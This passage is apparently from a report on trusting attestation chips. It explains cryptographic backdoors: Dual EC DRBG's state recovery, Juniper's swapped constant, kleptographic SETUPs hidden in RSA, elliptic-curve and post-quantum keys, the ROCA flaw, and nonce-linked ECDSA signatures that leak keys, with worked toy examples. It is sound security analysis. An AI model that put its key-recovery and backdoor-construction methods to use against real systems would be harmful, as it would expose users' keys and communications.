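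A computer can find sQ quickly even when s is enormous, because it can keep doubling Q to get 2Q, 4Q, 8Q and so on. Finding s from Q and sQ is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to solve it on a curve this large. The security of ECDSA signatures depends on the same problem.

The backdoor also relies on the fact that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying sQ by d gives the same point as multiplying dQ by s, since both are the sum of ds copies of Q.

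### From one output to the next state

The generator stores a secret 256-bit number, s, called its state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how it uses s twice in each round:

- For the output, it computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and releases the other 240 bits (30 bytes).
- For the next state, it computes sP and takes the x-coordinate, which replaces s.

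Someone who sees the output can't work back to s. But an attacker who knows a number d with P = dQ doesn't need s, because

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The attacker multiplies the output point by d and gets sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state. With that state, the attacker can compute all of the generator's future output.

The attacker can recover the 16 missing bits by trying all 65,536 possible values and using the curve equation to find a matching y for each resulting x. About half of the x values have no point on the curve. The others have two, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same next state, so the attacker keeps only one. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, put the number of remaining candidates at about 2^15, or 32,768. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, computes the output that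 would follow and compares it with the generator's actual output. Two more bytes of output usually leave one to three candidates, and a little more output identifies the correct one.

Dropping more bits would have closed the backdoor, because each dropped bit doubles the attacker's work. Shumow and Ferguson (2007), in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, suggested dropping half of the x-coordinate, which would leave about 2^127 candidates, far too many to try.

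### The same attack with small numbers

Powers modulo a prime behave the same way, with Q^s in place of sQ. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues describe Dual EC in this notation in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015). In a toy generator with prime 97, Q = 5 and secret d = 7, P is 5^7 modulo 97, which is 40. The generator starts with s = 11 and releases only the last digit of each result.

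| State, s | 5^s modulo 97 | Digit released | Next state, 40^s modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 71 | 1 | 23 |
| 23 | 82 | 2 | 14 |
| 14 | 48 | 8 | 25 |
| 25 | 13 | 3 | 90 |

Suppose the attacker sees the digits 1 and 2. The full number behind the 1 must be 1, 11, 21 or one of the other seven numbers below 97 that end in 1. The attacker raises each to the power d = 7 to get a possible next state, then works out the digit that would follow. In order, the ten candidates give 5, 4, 3, 5, 6, 9, 8, 2, 6 and 8. Only 71 gives the 2 that the attacker saw, so the next state is 71^7 modulo 97, which is 23. From that state, the attacker can predict the 8, the 3 and every later digit.

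An outsider who knew only 97, 5 and 40 could find d in this example by trying a few powers of 5. On P-256, finding d means solving the discrete logarithm problem.

### From standard to withdrawal

Dual EC was included in an international standard before the American one. In 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft standard on random number generators without Dual EC. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later used. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

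In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors of the American standard, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key can calculate d at once. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

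As early as January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that explained how to exploit the backdoor and how to avoid it. The designer can avoid it by hashing a public string and turning the result into Q. Some d still links P and Q, but nobody can know it. Ferguson raised the attack with the American standards committee the same year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted to keep them for existing devices. NIST added instructions for users to generate their own points, but products still had to use the NSA's points to pass federal certification.

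NIST published the standard in June 2006 and revised it in March 2007, making the backdoor more useful. Software can mix extra input, such as the time, into the state s before each request. In the 2006 version this often defeated the attack. The attacker could compute sP, but the generator mixed the input into s before multiplying by P, and there is no known way to get the second result from the first. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request, before any new input arrives. The attacker can compute that update and then only has to guess the input. The official reason for the extra update was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without restoring the attack.

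Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, warned publicly at a cryptography conference in August 2007 that the generator's security depended on nobody knowing d, and that nobody outside knew how Q had been chosen. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, told readers of Wired not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST kept it in the standard, saying that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

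In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a programme to make commercial products and standards easier to exploit, with a budget of about $250 million a year. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that the two Microsoft researchers found. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that month. By then dozens of commercial encryption libraries offered it, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST removed Dual EC from its standard in April 2014, according to conference slides for *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*.

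### What is known about the NSA's intent?

The algebra proves that whoever generated the points could have kept d. Kelsey's statements and emails establish that the NSA supplied the generator and the points and resisted an open way of choosing Q. We can only infer that the agency kept d and meant to use it. Nobody has published d for the standard points, and nobody can tell from the points whether anyone has it.

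Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in 2014 that the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He said it was also happy for others to use their own parameters. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the NSA has not publicly explained the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. The payment is especially hard to reconcile with George's innocent explanation, because it encouraged other people to use the generator. Together with the reported memos, this makes a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely explanation.

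### What does it cost to use?

In April 2014, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues posted a paper in which they generated their own points and recovered real data. George also said in May that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had. The researchers studied TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A server sends some random values unencrypted at the start of a connection, then uses the same generator to make secret keys. The researchers replaced Q in several encryption libraries with a point whose d they knew, recorded connections and broke them.

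| Library | What the attacker has | Longest time on 16 processors | Processors for an average of one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | A full 30-byte output | 2 seconds | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes of an output | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| Windows SChannel | 28 bytes from an earlier connection | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| Windows SChannel | A single connection | 3 hours | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | All extra input except the exact microsecond | 1 second | 3 |
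| OpenSSL, repaired | As above, but without the process number | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

Small design choices account for most of the differences. An attacker who sees 28 bytes of output instead of 30 has to guess 32 bits instead of 16, which is 65,536 times the work. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and the process number into each request, so the attacker has to guess those too. OpenSSL's certified version also had a bug that shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, so the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator.

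Checkoway and colleagues estimated that even the slower attacks would typically use between $0.00001 and $1 of electricity each. They also recovered servers' long-term signing keys. If a server signs with DSA or ECDSA, the attacker can predict the nonce and solve for the key, even if a secure random number generator created the key years earlier.

A 2008 proposal called Extended Random would have made such attacks easier by letting TLS send longer random values in the clear. For a server that normally reveals 28 bytes, it cuts the search from about 2^31 candidates to 2^15. An NSA employee co-wrote the proposal at the request of the US Department of Defense. *Extended Random* (2014), a web page by researchers studying Dual EC, identifies no security benefit from the proposal. It leaves open whether the NSA mistakenly believed there was one or wanted to make attacks easier. The proposal never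 became a standard, although RSA wrote code for it.

### Juniper's replaced constant

In the best-documented abuse of Dual EC in a real product, an intruder changed Q in Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the devices' operating system.

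Juniper added Dual EC in October 2008, with its own Q. The output was supposed to pass through a second generator, X9.31, which would have hidden it from an attacker. X9.31 was meant to run in a loop that filled a 32-byte buffer and stopped once a counter passed 31. But the routine that prepared X9.31 used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran. That routine had also put raw Dual EC output in the same buffer, and the device used this as its random numbers. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this code but failed to find it.

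The same release lengthened the random values that the device sent in the clear from 20 bytes to 32. With 20 bytes, an attacker would have had to guess 96 bits, but 32 bytes contain one complete output and the start of the next. The device also began preparing these public values in advance, usually before the secret keys for the same connection, so an attacker could often break a connection using only a recording of it. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a device they had bought, after installing their own Q.

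In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the new constant would pass. Whoever knew the d for the new Q could now read the traffic, and any d known for the original Q was useless. Nobody else could have detected the change by measuring the output. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first repair put the old Q back, and it did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' results.

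Paterson (2017) attributes the replacement to "persons unknown". Juniper has not explained how it generated its original Q or why it chose Dual EC, so the 2008 changes could have been deliberate or a remarkable series of mistakes. In either case, someone else had to change little more than one number to take over a backdoor that only one party can use.

### Which generators can have such a backdoor?

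Dual EC's output is slightly biased, which is a flaw from the attacker's point of view. Dodis and colleagues cite a test that distinguishes one output from random bits with an advantage of about 1 in 100. They proved that a generator can have a backdoor and still look perfectly random to everyone without the key if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look like random bits. Several encryption schemes are believed to have this property.

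A designer can turn public-key encryption into a backdoored generator by building in a public key. In each round, the generator uses its state to create a new secret and encrypts that secret with the public key. It releases the ciphertext as its random output and keeps the secret as its next state. Anyone with the private key can decrypt the output to get the next state. Dual EC is essentially this construction with ElGamal encryption, except that it drops some bits of each output.

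Conversely, a backdoored generator can be used to send a secret bit. The sender transmits the generator's output for a 1 and truly random bits for a 0. Only someone with the backdoor key can tell them apart. A single bit sent this way may be unreliable, but repeating the process and combining the results gives proper encryption.

This helps explain why nobody has reported such a backdoor in a generator built only from a cipher like AES. There is no known way to build public-key encryption from such ciphers alone. However, the theorem only covers backdoors that nobody but their creator can use, even when outsiders know the whole design, so it doesn't rule out a chip with a secret AES key or stuck bits.

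Hashing the output would stop the ordinary attack on Dual EC, but Dodis and colleagues show that a designer who knows the hash function in advance can build a generator that gets around this defence. The generator encrypts its state, then keeps producing candidate outputs until the first bit of the hashed result matches the next bit of the ciphertext. Each output therefore leaks one bit of the encrypted state while still looking random. Adding a random value, called a salt, to the hash prevents this if the designer couldn't know the salt when building the generator. Rivals could generate the salt jointly.

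Adding fresh entropy does not always stop a backdoor from exposing earlier outputs. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) describes a generator that accepts new entropy properly but keeps encrypted copies of its state from the last k refreshes. About half of its outputs consist of these copies, scrambled afresh each time so that they look random. An attacker who sees such an output can decrypt it and recompute outputs from before the refreshes. For any given pair of outputs, one seen and one targeted, the attack has about a one in four chance of success, because the seen output has to be a set of copies and the target has to be an ordinary output.

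Degabriele and colleagues proved that the size of the generator's memory limits how many past states an attacker can recover, since a small state can't store much about the entropy it has used. They left open whether a backdoor could also predict states after a future refresh. With Dual EC, new entropy that the attacker can't guess interrupts the prediction, but the attacker can use the next visible output to resume it.

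### Inside an attestation chip

Suppose a chip generates a 32-byte random value and includes it in each report, for example as a challenge to the Verifier, then generates a nonce to sign the report with ECDSA. If both come from Dual EC, a vendor state that knows d can use the public value to recover the generator's internal state, compute the nonce and solve for the attestation key. One report would be enough, and the calculation should take seconds, as it did with BSAFE for C.

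The attack needs some raw output; according to the Certicom application, an output seen only through a one-way function is not enough. An ECDSA signature reveals its nonce only in that form, so this particular attack does not work against a chip that publishes signatures and no other random values. Checkoway and colleagues suggest shorter public values, hashing the output before release, and separate generators for public values and secret keys. These measures make accidents like Juniper's less dangerous, but a Verifier would still need to know that a hostile manufacturer had implemented them.

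A closed chip could also run a generator like this while its documents name an approved one. Juniper's devices in effect did this. A laboratory certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator and missed that X9.31 never ran. Certification tests that feed in a known seed and check the output also offer little protection, because a chip could use the approved algorithm only during the test. The accidental bug in OpenSSL shows that test mode can mislead, since the fault never appeared there.

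Dual EC's slowness might reveal its use. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues put its speed at about a hundredth of that of the other standard generators, even with every known optimisation. The slowness would be obvious in a chip that delivers hundreds of megabytes of random numbers a second, but much less so in one that signs a few reports a day. A chip that makes ECDSA signatures also already has circuits or code for multiplying curve points, so their presence would not be suspicious.

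A rival that took the chip apart might find an unexplained Q, which would be suspicious but would not reveal d. If Q is in firmware rather than fixed in the silicon, anyone who can install an accepted update could replace it. A rival could take over the backdoor this way without the vendor state noticing.

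## How can key generation give the maker the key?

The maker can generate each private key on a factory computer, write it into the chip and keep a copy. It then has no need to rig the chip's random numbers. At 32 bytes per key, copies for a million chips take up 32 megabytes. If the chip generates its own key instead, the maker can rig the procedure so that the public key contains encrypted information that helps recover the private key.

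### Keys made at the factory

Flashbots describes key injection, or writing a key into the chip from outside, as common practice. It gives the example of a secret that Intel installs for its SGX security system. The factory often stores the injected key by burning tiny fuses in the chip.

Examining a chip under a microscope can't show whether somebody kept a copy of its key, because copying a key changes nothing in the chip. A hardware trojan is a physical change, so an inspector has at least some hope of finding it. Even an inspector who managed to read the key from the fuses would see only an ordinary random number, and reading it would expose the key to one more person.

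Flashbots therefore rule out injection and compare two ways for a chip to make its own key. One is to generate it from electrical noise with an on-chip RNG. Designers can build the key storage so that its only incoming wires come from the generator, and an inspector could check that wiring. The chip can also generate the key only after it reaches its owner, when the packaging and testing companies no longer have access to the chip. Storage is a weak point because blown fuses are relatively large, so a physical attacker may be able to read them. Newer types of memory might be harder to read, but researchers have studied their security less.

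The other way is to use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives the key from accidental differences between chips. For example, two circuit paths with the same design differ slightly in speed, and comparing many such pairs produces a string of bits. The chip measures these differences again whenever it needs the key, and corrects small errors so that the key is always the same. The key's security depends on the differences providing enough entropy and on any close physical examination disturbing them. But the key exists as soon as the factory has made the chip, so a PUF lacks the advantage of delaying key generation until delivery.

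Flashbots favour combining the two, which would give an attacker two keys to compromise. They also suggest sampling the generator to check its output. That would catch a crude fault, but Becker and colleagues' trojan passed such tests. A PUF is open to the same kind of tampering. Flashbots think dopant changes that reduce its entropy may be among the hardest trojans to detect with infrared imaging. Neither method helps if the maker has rigged the next step, which turns random numbers into keys.

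### An encrypted hint in the public key

In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung asked what a manufacturer could hide in a cryptographic device that users treat as a sealed box. The question was topical because the United States was offering Capstone, a hardware encryption technology with a built-in way for the authorities to recover keys. Young and Yung called their answer a SETUP, short for Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection, and they named the wider subject kleptography.

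A chip with a SETUP has inputs and outputs that match its public specification. It contains the maker's public encryption key but not the matching private key. Its output includes the user's secret in a form that the maker can easily extract. Everyone else sees output that looks like an ordinary chip's, and even someone who takes the chip apart and finds the mechanism can't work out the chip's past or future keys.

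In RSA, for example, the public key contains a number, n, that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds p can divide n by it to get q, then compute the private key. In a toy example, the maker's public key has modulus 33 and exponent 3, and only the maker knows the private exponent, 7.

- The chip picks a secret prime, p = 31.
- It encrypts p with the maker's public key. 31³ modulo 33 is 25.
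- It looks for a second prime, q, that makes p × q a four-digit number starting with 25. The candidates are 81, 82 and 83, and only 83 is prime.
- It publishes n = 31 × 83 = 2573.

The maker takes the first two digits, 25, and computes 25⁷ modulo 33, which is 31. Dividing 2573 by 31 gives the other prime, 83.

A key of realistic size has plenty of room for the hint. *A Space Efficient Backdoor in RSA and Its Applications* (2006) puts the available space at about half the bits of n, or roughly 1,024 bits in a 2048-bit key. The paper presents its backdoor as a way for an authorised body to recover users' keys, and describes it as faster than all earlier ones. A SETUP would not necessarily slow key generation enough to be noticed, because Young and Yung's first RSA implementation already compared well in speed with PGP, a popular encryption program.

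The maker never has to contact the chip again. It can read the hint from the attestation chip's public key, which is in the certificate that every Verifier needs to see, so the chip doesn't have to send anything secretly.

To everyone else, n looks like an ordinary product of two primes. Its leading digits look random, as they would in an honest key, because good encryption makes the hidden prime look random. The toy version is easier to detect because a number modulo 33 is never more than 32. This means n never starts with 33 or anything higher, and a tester who collected enough keys would notice. In 1997 Young and Yung added a step, probabilistic bias removal, to even out such patterns.

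Someone who opens the chip finds the maker's public key, 33 and 3, but not the private exponent, 7. At full size, finding the private exponent would require factoring the maker's RSA modulus. The reverse engineer would have good evidence of a backdoor but could not use the backdoor against any chip. With Becker and colleagues' stuck bits, however, opening one chip could expose all the others made from the same masks.

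### Weak, regular and strong

Young and Yung distinguished three grades of SETUP, which differ in who can recognise a rigged key. In all three, only the maker can recover the keys.

| Grade | Who, apart from the maker, can tell a rigged key from an honest one? |
|---|---|
| Weak | An owner who can examine the private key |
| Regular | Nobody, as long as the mechanism stays secret |
| Strong | Nobody, even after studying the chip's full design |

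The toy scheme could not be strong, because an owner who had found the maker's public key in the chip and knew p = 31 could encrypt p, get 25 and see that n starts with 25. To prevent this check, the chip could add random padding to p before encrypting it and then discard the padding. The same prime would then have a huge number of possible ciphertexts, and the owner would not know which to expect. If the chip rigged only some of its keys, the owner could not tell which.

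A weak SETUP may be enough for an attestation chip, because the Prover is not supposed to have access to the private key and so cannot check whether it was generated honestly.

### Elliptic curve and post-quantum keys

Elliptic curve public keys have less room for a hint. The private key is a number, a, and the public key is the point aG, where G is a fixed public point. A chip can't choose a and also choose most of the bits of aG. It can try different values of a until a few bits of aG match the hint, but each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries.

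Young and Yung's 1997 method avoids this limit by using two keys, so that the maker can compute the second private key from the first public key. In simplified form, the chip contains a point Y = vG, and only the maker knows v. The chip chooses its first private key, a, at random and publishes aG. It then computes aY and uses a hash of the result as its second private key. The maker can also get aY by multiplying aG by v, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as in the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG. Hashing aY then gives the maker the second private key. If the chip keeps generating keys this way, the maker can compute every private key except the first.

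Young and Yung applied the method to Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two devices use temporary key pairs to agree on a shared secret. A chip that used the method to create a new pair for every session would keep giving the maker keys for reading data. If it also used the method for attestation keys, the maker could sign reports too.

The new standards meant to resist quantum computers have the same problem. In two that NIST published in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, the chip expands a 32-byte random seed into everything it needs to decrypt or sign. A factory that kept the seed could rebuild the key, and a weakened random number generator would make the seed guessable.

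ML-KEM and ML-DSA public keys also have room for a hint to the maker, because both include a 32-byte value that looks random. An honest chip hashes its secret seed, publishes one part of the result as this value and derives its secret numbers from another part. A rigged chip could instead publish a temporary elliptic curve public key, disguised as random bits, and derive its secret numbers from a secret that this key lets it share with the maker.

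An owner who could see the original seed could repeat the hashing and find that the public value didn't match, but an attestation chip would normally keep the seed secret. Someone else with a large quantum computer could also use the backdoor by taking the maker's public key from an opened chip and breaking the elliptic curve part. Post-quantum encryption would protect the backdoor better, but an ML-KEM ciphertext is at least 768 bytes long and would not fit in the 32-byte value.

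Researchers have studied these attacks under two names, Young and Yung's "kleptography" and "algorithm substitution attacks". Mihir Bellare and colleagues introduced the second, a version of the first, in 2014 after the Snowden disclosures. In both, the attacker replaces an honest implementation with one that appears to work normally. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Yeh (2025) compares the two, proposes a single definition that covers the attackers' various goals, and classifies earlier attacks as strong or weak according to their structure and how hard they are to detect.

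### ROCA: a pattern in the primes

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that anyone could use public keys alone to calculate some of the RSA private keys made by certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The weakness, known as ROCA after the paper's title, came from the way Infineon's software library turned random numbers into primes, not from the chips' random number generators.

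Every prime from the library had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a modulo M).

For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701. The chip chose only k and a at random.

The library probably generated primes this way for speed. To find a large prime, a chip normally tests random numbers until one passes, which is slow on a smartcard. No power of 65537 is divisible by any of the primes in M, and adding a multiple of M doesn't change that. So every number the library tried had no small factors and was more likely to be prime than a random one.

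The formula greatly reduced the number of possible primes. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long, but k contributes only about 53 bits of entropy and a about 256. The total of 309 bits is still far too much to search directly, but the keys can be broken because their primes follow a pattern.

It also makes them easy to recognise. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and multiplying powers of 10 modulo 11 gives only 1 or 10. Since n is the product of two of the library's primes, it also leaves a remainder of 1 or 10. For 37, the only possible remainders are 1, 10 and 26. About one ordinary key in 60 matches both patterns by chance. Nemec and colleagues' full test uses the first 39 primes, takes microseconds, and has about one chance in 2^154 of flagging an ordinary key. In the researchers' trials, it flagged none of a million keys from OpenSSL and all of three million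 keys from the Infineon library.

### What did an attack cost?

To factor n, Nemec and colleagues adapted a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith that can calculate a whole prime factor from half of its bits. The method works just as well with the remainder of p modulo a large enough number. Someone who guessed a correctly would know p modulo M, and M has 971 bits, more than the 512 needed. But there are about 2^255 values of a to try.

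M was larger than Coppersmith's method needed, so the researchers reduced the guessing by removing some of its small prime factors, which left a 553-bit number. The key's primes keep the same pattern modulo this smaller number, but there are only about 21 billion possibilities to try. Each attempt took about a fifth of a second.

| Key size | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers, 2017 |
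|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

On average an attack would take half as long and cost half as much. The work is easy to divide, so about 51,000 cores could break any affected 2048-bit key within a day. Nemec and colleagues estimated that an attacker who already owned the computers would spend at most $944 on electricity.

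The 4096-bit keys are weaker than the 3072-bit ones because the library used a larger M for them. M is about 96% as long as each prime in a 4096-bit key, compared with about 63% in a 3072-bit key, so the pattern reveals much more about the primes.

### Have the 2026 advances in factoring changed this?

Ordinary RSA keys are much harder to factor. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit test number without any such pattern, took about 2,700 core-years. A ROCA key more than twice as long takes at most 141, although the two projects measured their times on different processors.

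The RSA-250 record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online collection of notable primes. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit RSA-896 using Claude and idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that DeepMind's agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and had cut the cost of forging signatures with them. Ivezic and Kovacs both say that ordinary 2048-bit keys remain secure against today's computers.

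These results concern numbers without the ROCA pattern, so they don't change the cost of breaking ROCA keys. At 1024 bits, they narrow the cost gap between breaking a sound key and breaking a flawed one, but a flawed key already cost at most $76 to break. At 2048 bits the gap is still enormous, so a maker would gain a great deal from building in a pattern like ROCA's.

A practical method for factoring any 2048-bit number would expose every RSA attestation key of that size, and a maker would no longer need a special pattern. In late November, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. The article gives as a likely source of the rumour six AI-written papers from Google Research, which prove how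 long the best existing method takes but don't offer a faster one. But on 5 December, *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online.

### At least five years in use

Infineon's library was in use by 2012. The researchers found the weakness at the end of January 2017, told Infineon within days and made it public in October. Chips with the library had passed security certification under the US standard FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification.

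The researchers worked out the formula from a large number of private keys, without having the source code or compiled code and without taking a chip apart. In an earlier study of keys exported from smartcards, they had noticed that the Infineon keys left an uneven spread of remainders when divided by small primes. An attestation chip that never exports private keys would have given them less to study, although the public keys show an uneven pattern too.

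Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. *Public disclosure* (2017), from CRoCS, the Czech university laboratory behind much of the work, reported that about 760,000 weak keys had already been confirmed. In Estonia, the researchers found weak keys in more than half of a sample of 130,152 citizens' identity documents. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft.

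Some of the affected chips were attestation chips called Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). Many laptops have a TPM, which can sign reports about the software the machine has loaded. Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models and found that 10 had TPMs that produced weak keys. Version 1.2 of the TPM standard supports only 2048-bit RSA keys, so an attacker could have obtained a chip's attestation key for about $40,000 or less and forged its reports. The chip's permanent identity key was an even better target because the chip's owner can't replace it.

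CRoCS advised owners to install updates, replace the device, switch to elliptic curve keys, which the flaw didn't affect, or generate an RSA key on another computer and copy it in. Copying in a key is reasonable for someone protecting their own email. In treaty verification, it brings back the problem of key injection, but this time the Prover could keep a copy. Nemec and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid relying on a single supplier, such as having several independent devices generate a key jointly.

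### Was ROCA a backdoor?

ROCA is generally regarded as a flaw, and nobody has shown that it was a backdoor. Faster key generation is a good innocent explanation. Nemec and colleagues noticed that the Infineon library's method resembles one that Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published for smartcards. The main difference is that Joye and Paillier's method picks a new random number where Infineon always used 65537, and their method doesn't have the same weakness.

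ROCA would also have been a poor backdoor for a state that wanted exclusive access, because anyone who worked out the formula, including the vendor's rivals, could recognise the keys and break them. This is some evidence that the flaw was not deliberate, but it is not proof, since a weakness that looks like a programmer's shortcut is easier to deny than a hidden encryption key.

A maker could also disguise the pattern better. Nemec and colleagues warn that a small change, such as using different numbers in place of 65537 for p and q, would defeat their test without necessarily making the keys safe. They found nothing suspicious in cards from five other manufacturers, but they were looking for Infineon's pattern.

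## How can a working chip leak its signing key?

Even if a chip generated its key properly and the maker never had a copy, the chip can later leak the key through its signatures. Nobody outside the chip can see how it chooses the secret nonce for each ECDSA signature. A chip can also leak its key physically, through its power use, radio signals or response times.

### One known nonce is enough

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. To make one, the chip hashes the message into a digest, h, and picks a nonce, k. It multiplies a fixed public point, G, by k and uses the x-coordinate of the result as r. Then it uses its private key, d, to compute

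s = (h + r·d)/k modulo q,

where q is a fixed public prime. Dividing by k here means finding the number that gives h + r·d when multiplied by k, modulo q.

Anyone who receives the signed message knows r, s and h. Someone who also knows k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h)/r modulo q.

A small example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1), q = 19 and a private key of 7.

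- The message has the digest 4, and the chip picks k = 3. The point 3G is (10, 6), so r = 10.
- The chip computes (4 + 10·7)/3 modulo 19, which gives s = 12.
- Someone who knows that k was 3 computes (12·3 − 4)/10 modulo 19 and gets 7, the private key.

An attacker can sometimes recover the key from two signatures without knowing either nonce. Verbücheln (2015) points out in *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* that this works if the nonces satisfy k₂ = a·k₁ + b and the attacker knows a and b. The two signature equations then have only two unknowns, k₁ and the signing key d. A chip that added one to its nonce each time would reveal its key to anyone who tested for that pattern.

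### Two signatures that only the maker can link

A vendor state would prefer a link between nonces that only it can use. Young and Yung showed how to build one into DSA and several other schemes, including elliptic curve ones, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (1997). Their method, a SETUP, links nonces the same way their rigged key generation links private keys, and it works even if the chip generated its key honestly.

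In simplified form, the chip again contains a point Y = vG, and only the vendor knows v. The chip uses a random nonce, k₁, for its first signature and a hash of k₁Y as the nonce, k₂, for its second.

The vendor can get the point k₁G from the first signature, because the ordinary signature check recomputes it. The vendor then multiplies that point by v to get k₁Y, uses k₁Y to derive k₂, and solves the second signature for the chip's private key.

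For an example on the toy curve, let v = 4, so Y = 4G = (3, 1). The chip's first signature is the one above, with k₁ = 3.

- The chip computes 3Y, which is (0, 11). As a stand-in for the hash, it adds the two coordinates and gets k₂ = 11.
- It signs a second message, with digest 6, and gets r = 13 and s = 14.
- The vendor recovers the point (10, 6) from the first signature and multiplies it by 4. This gives (0, 11), so k₂ must be 11.
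- The vendor computes (14·11 − 6)/13 modulo 19 and gets 7.

On a full-sized curve, an outsider who sees both signatures can't compute k₁Y without k₁ or v. Opening the chip reveals Y, but not v.

Someone who has the private key can work out every nonce the chip has used and look for a pattern. In Young and Yung's earlier attack on ElGamal signatures, a calculation on each pair of consecutive nonces gave the same value, Y, so an owner who tried it a few times would notice the repeats. The 1997 version prevents this with secret constants and a hash function that depends on a secret value in the chip.

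The attack requires the chip to store k₁ until it next signs, and the chip's designer to know in advance which curve it will use. Verbücheln notes that the second requirement was a big limitation in 1997, when users commonly generated their own mathematical parameters. Most elliptic curve products now use one of a few published curves, and the maker of an attestation chip can choose the curve.

Once the vendor has the key, it can also read other secrets from the signatures. Young and Yung describe a chip that sends 160 bits of its choice in the same two DSA signatures that leak the key. The vendor finds the key from the second signature, then uses the key to recover the first signature's nonce, which contains those bits. They note that this would be a good way to steal encryption keys. The Simmons channel they compare it with carried about 14 bits per signature.

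A vendor that is willing to put a secret key in the chip can recover the signing key from one signature. The chip can use the secret key to compute each nonce as a keyed hash of the message, and the vendor can repeat the calculation. This needs no memory between signatures, but anyone who extracts the secret key from the chip can use it too.

### Demonstrations on Bitcoin wallets

The best practical demonstrations involve hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's bitcoin and sign payments. Like an attestation chip, a wallet is supposed to keep its key inside and release only signatures. Anyone can read those signatures in Bitcoin's public ledger.

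*Dark Skippy* (Fournier, Farrow and Linus, 2024) showed that a wallet with malicious firmware can leak its master secret in two signatures. Previous estimates were dozens of signatures. The wallet derives all its keys from this secret, or seed, which is a 128-bit number that owners usually write down as 12 words. The firmware cuts the seed into two 64-bit halves and uses each half as a nonce.

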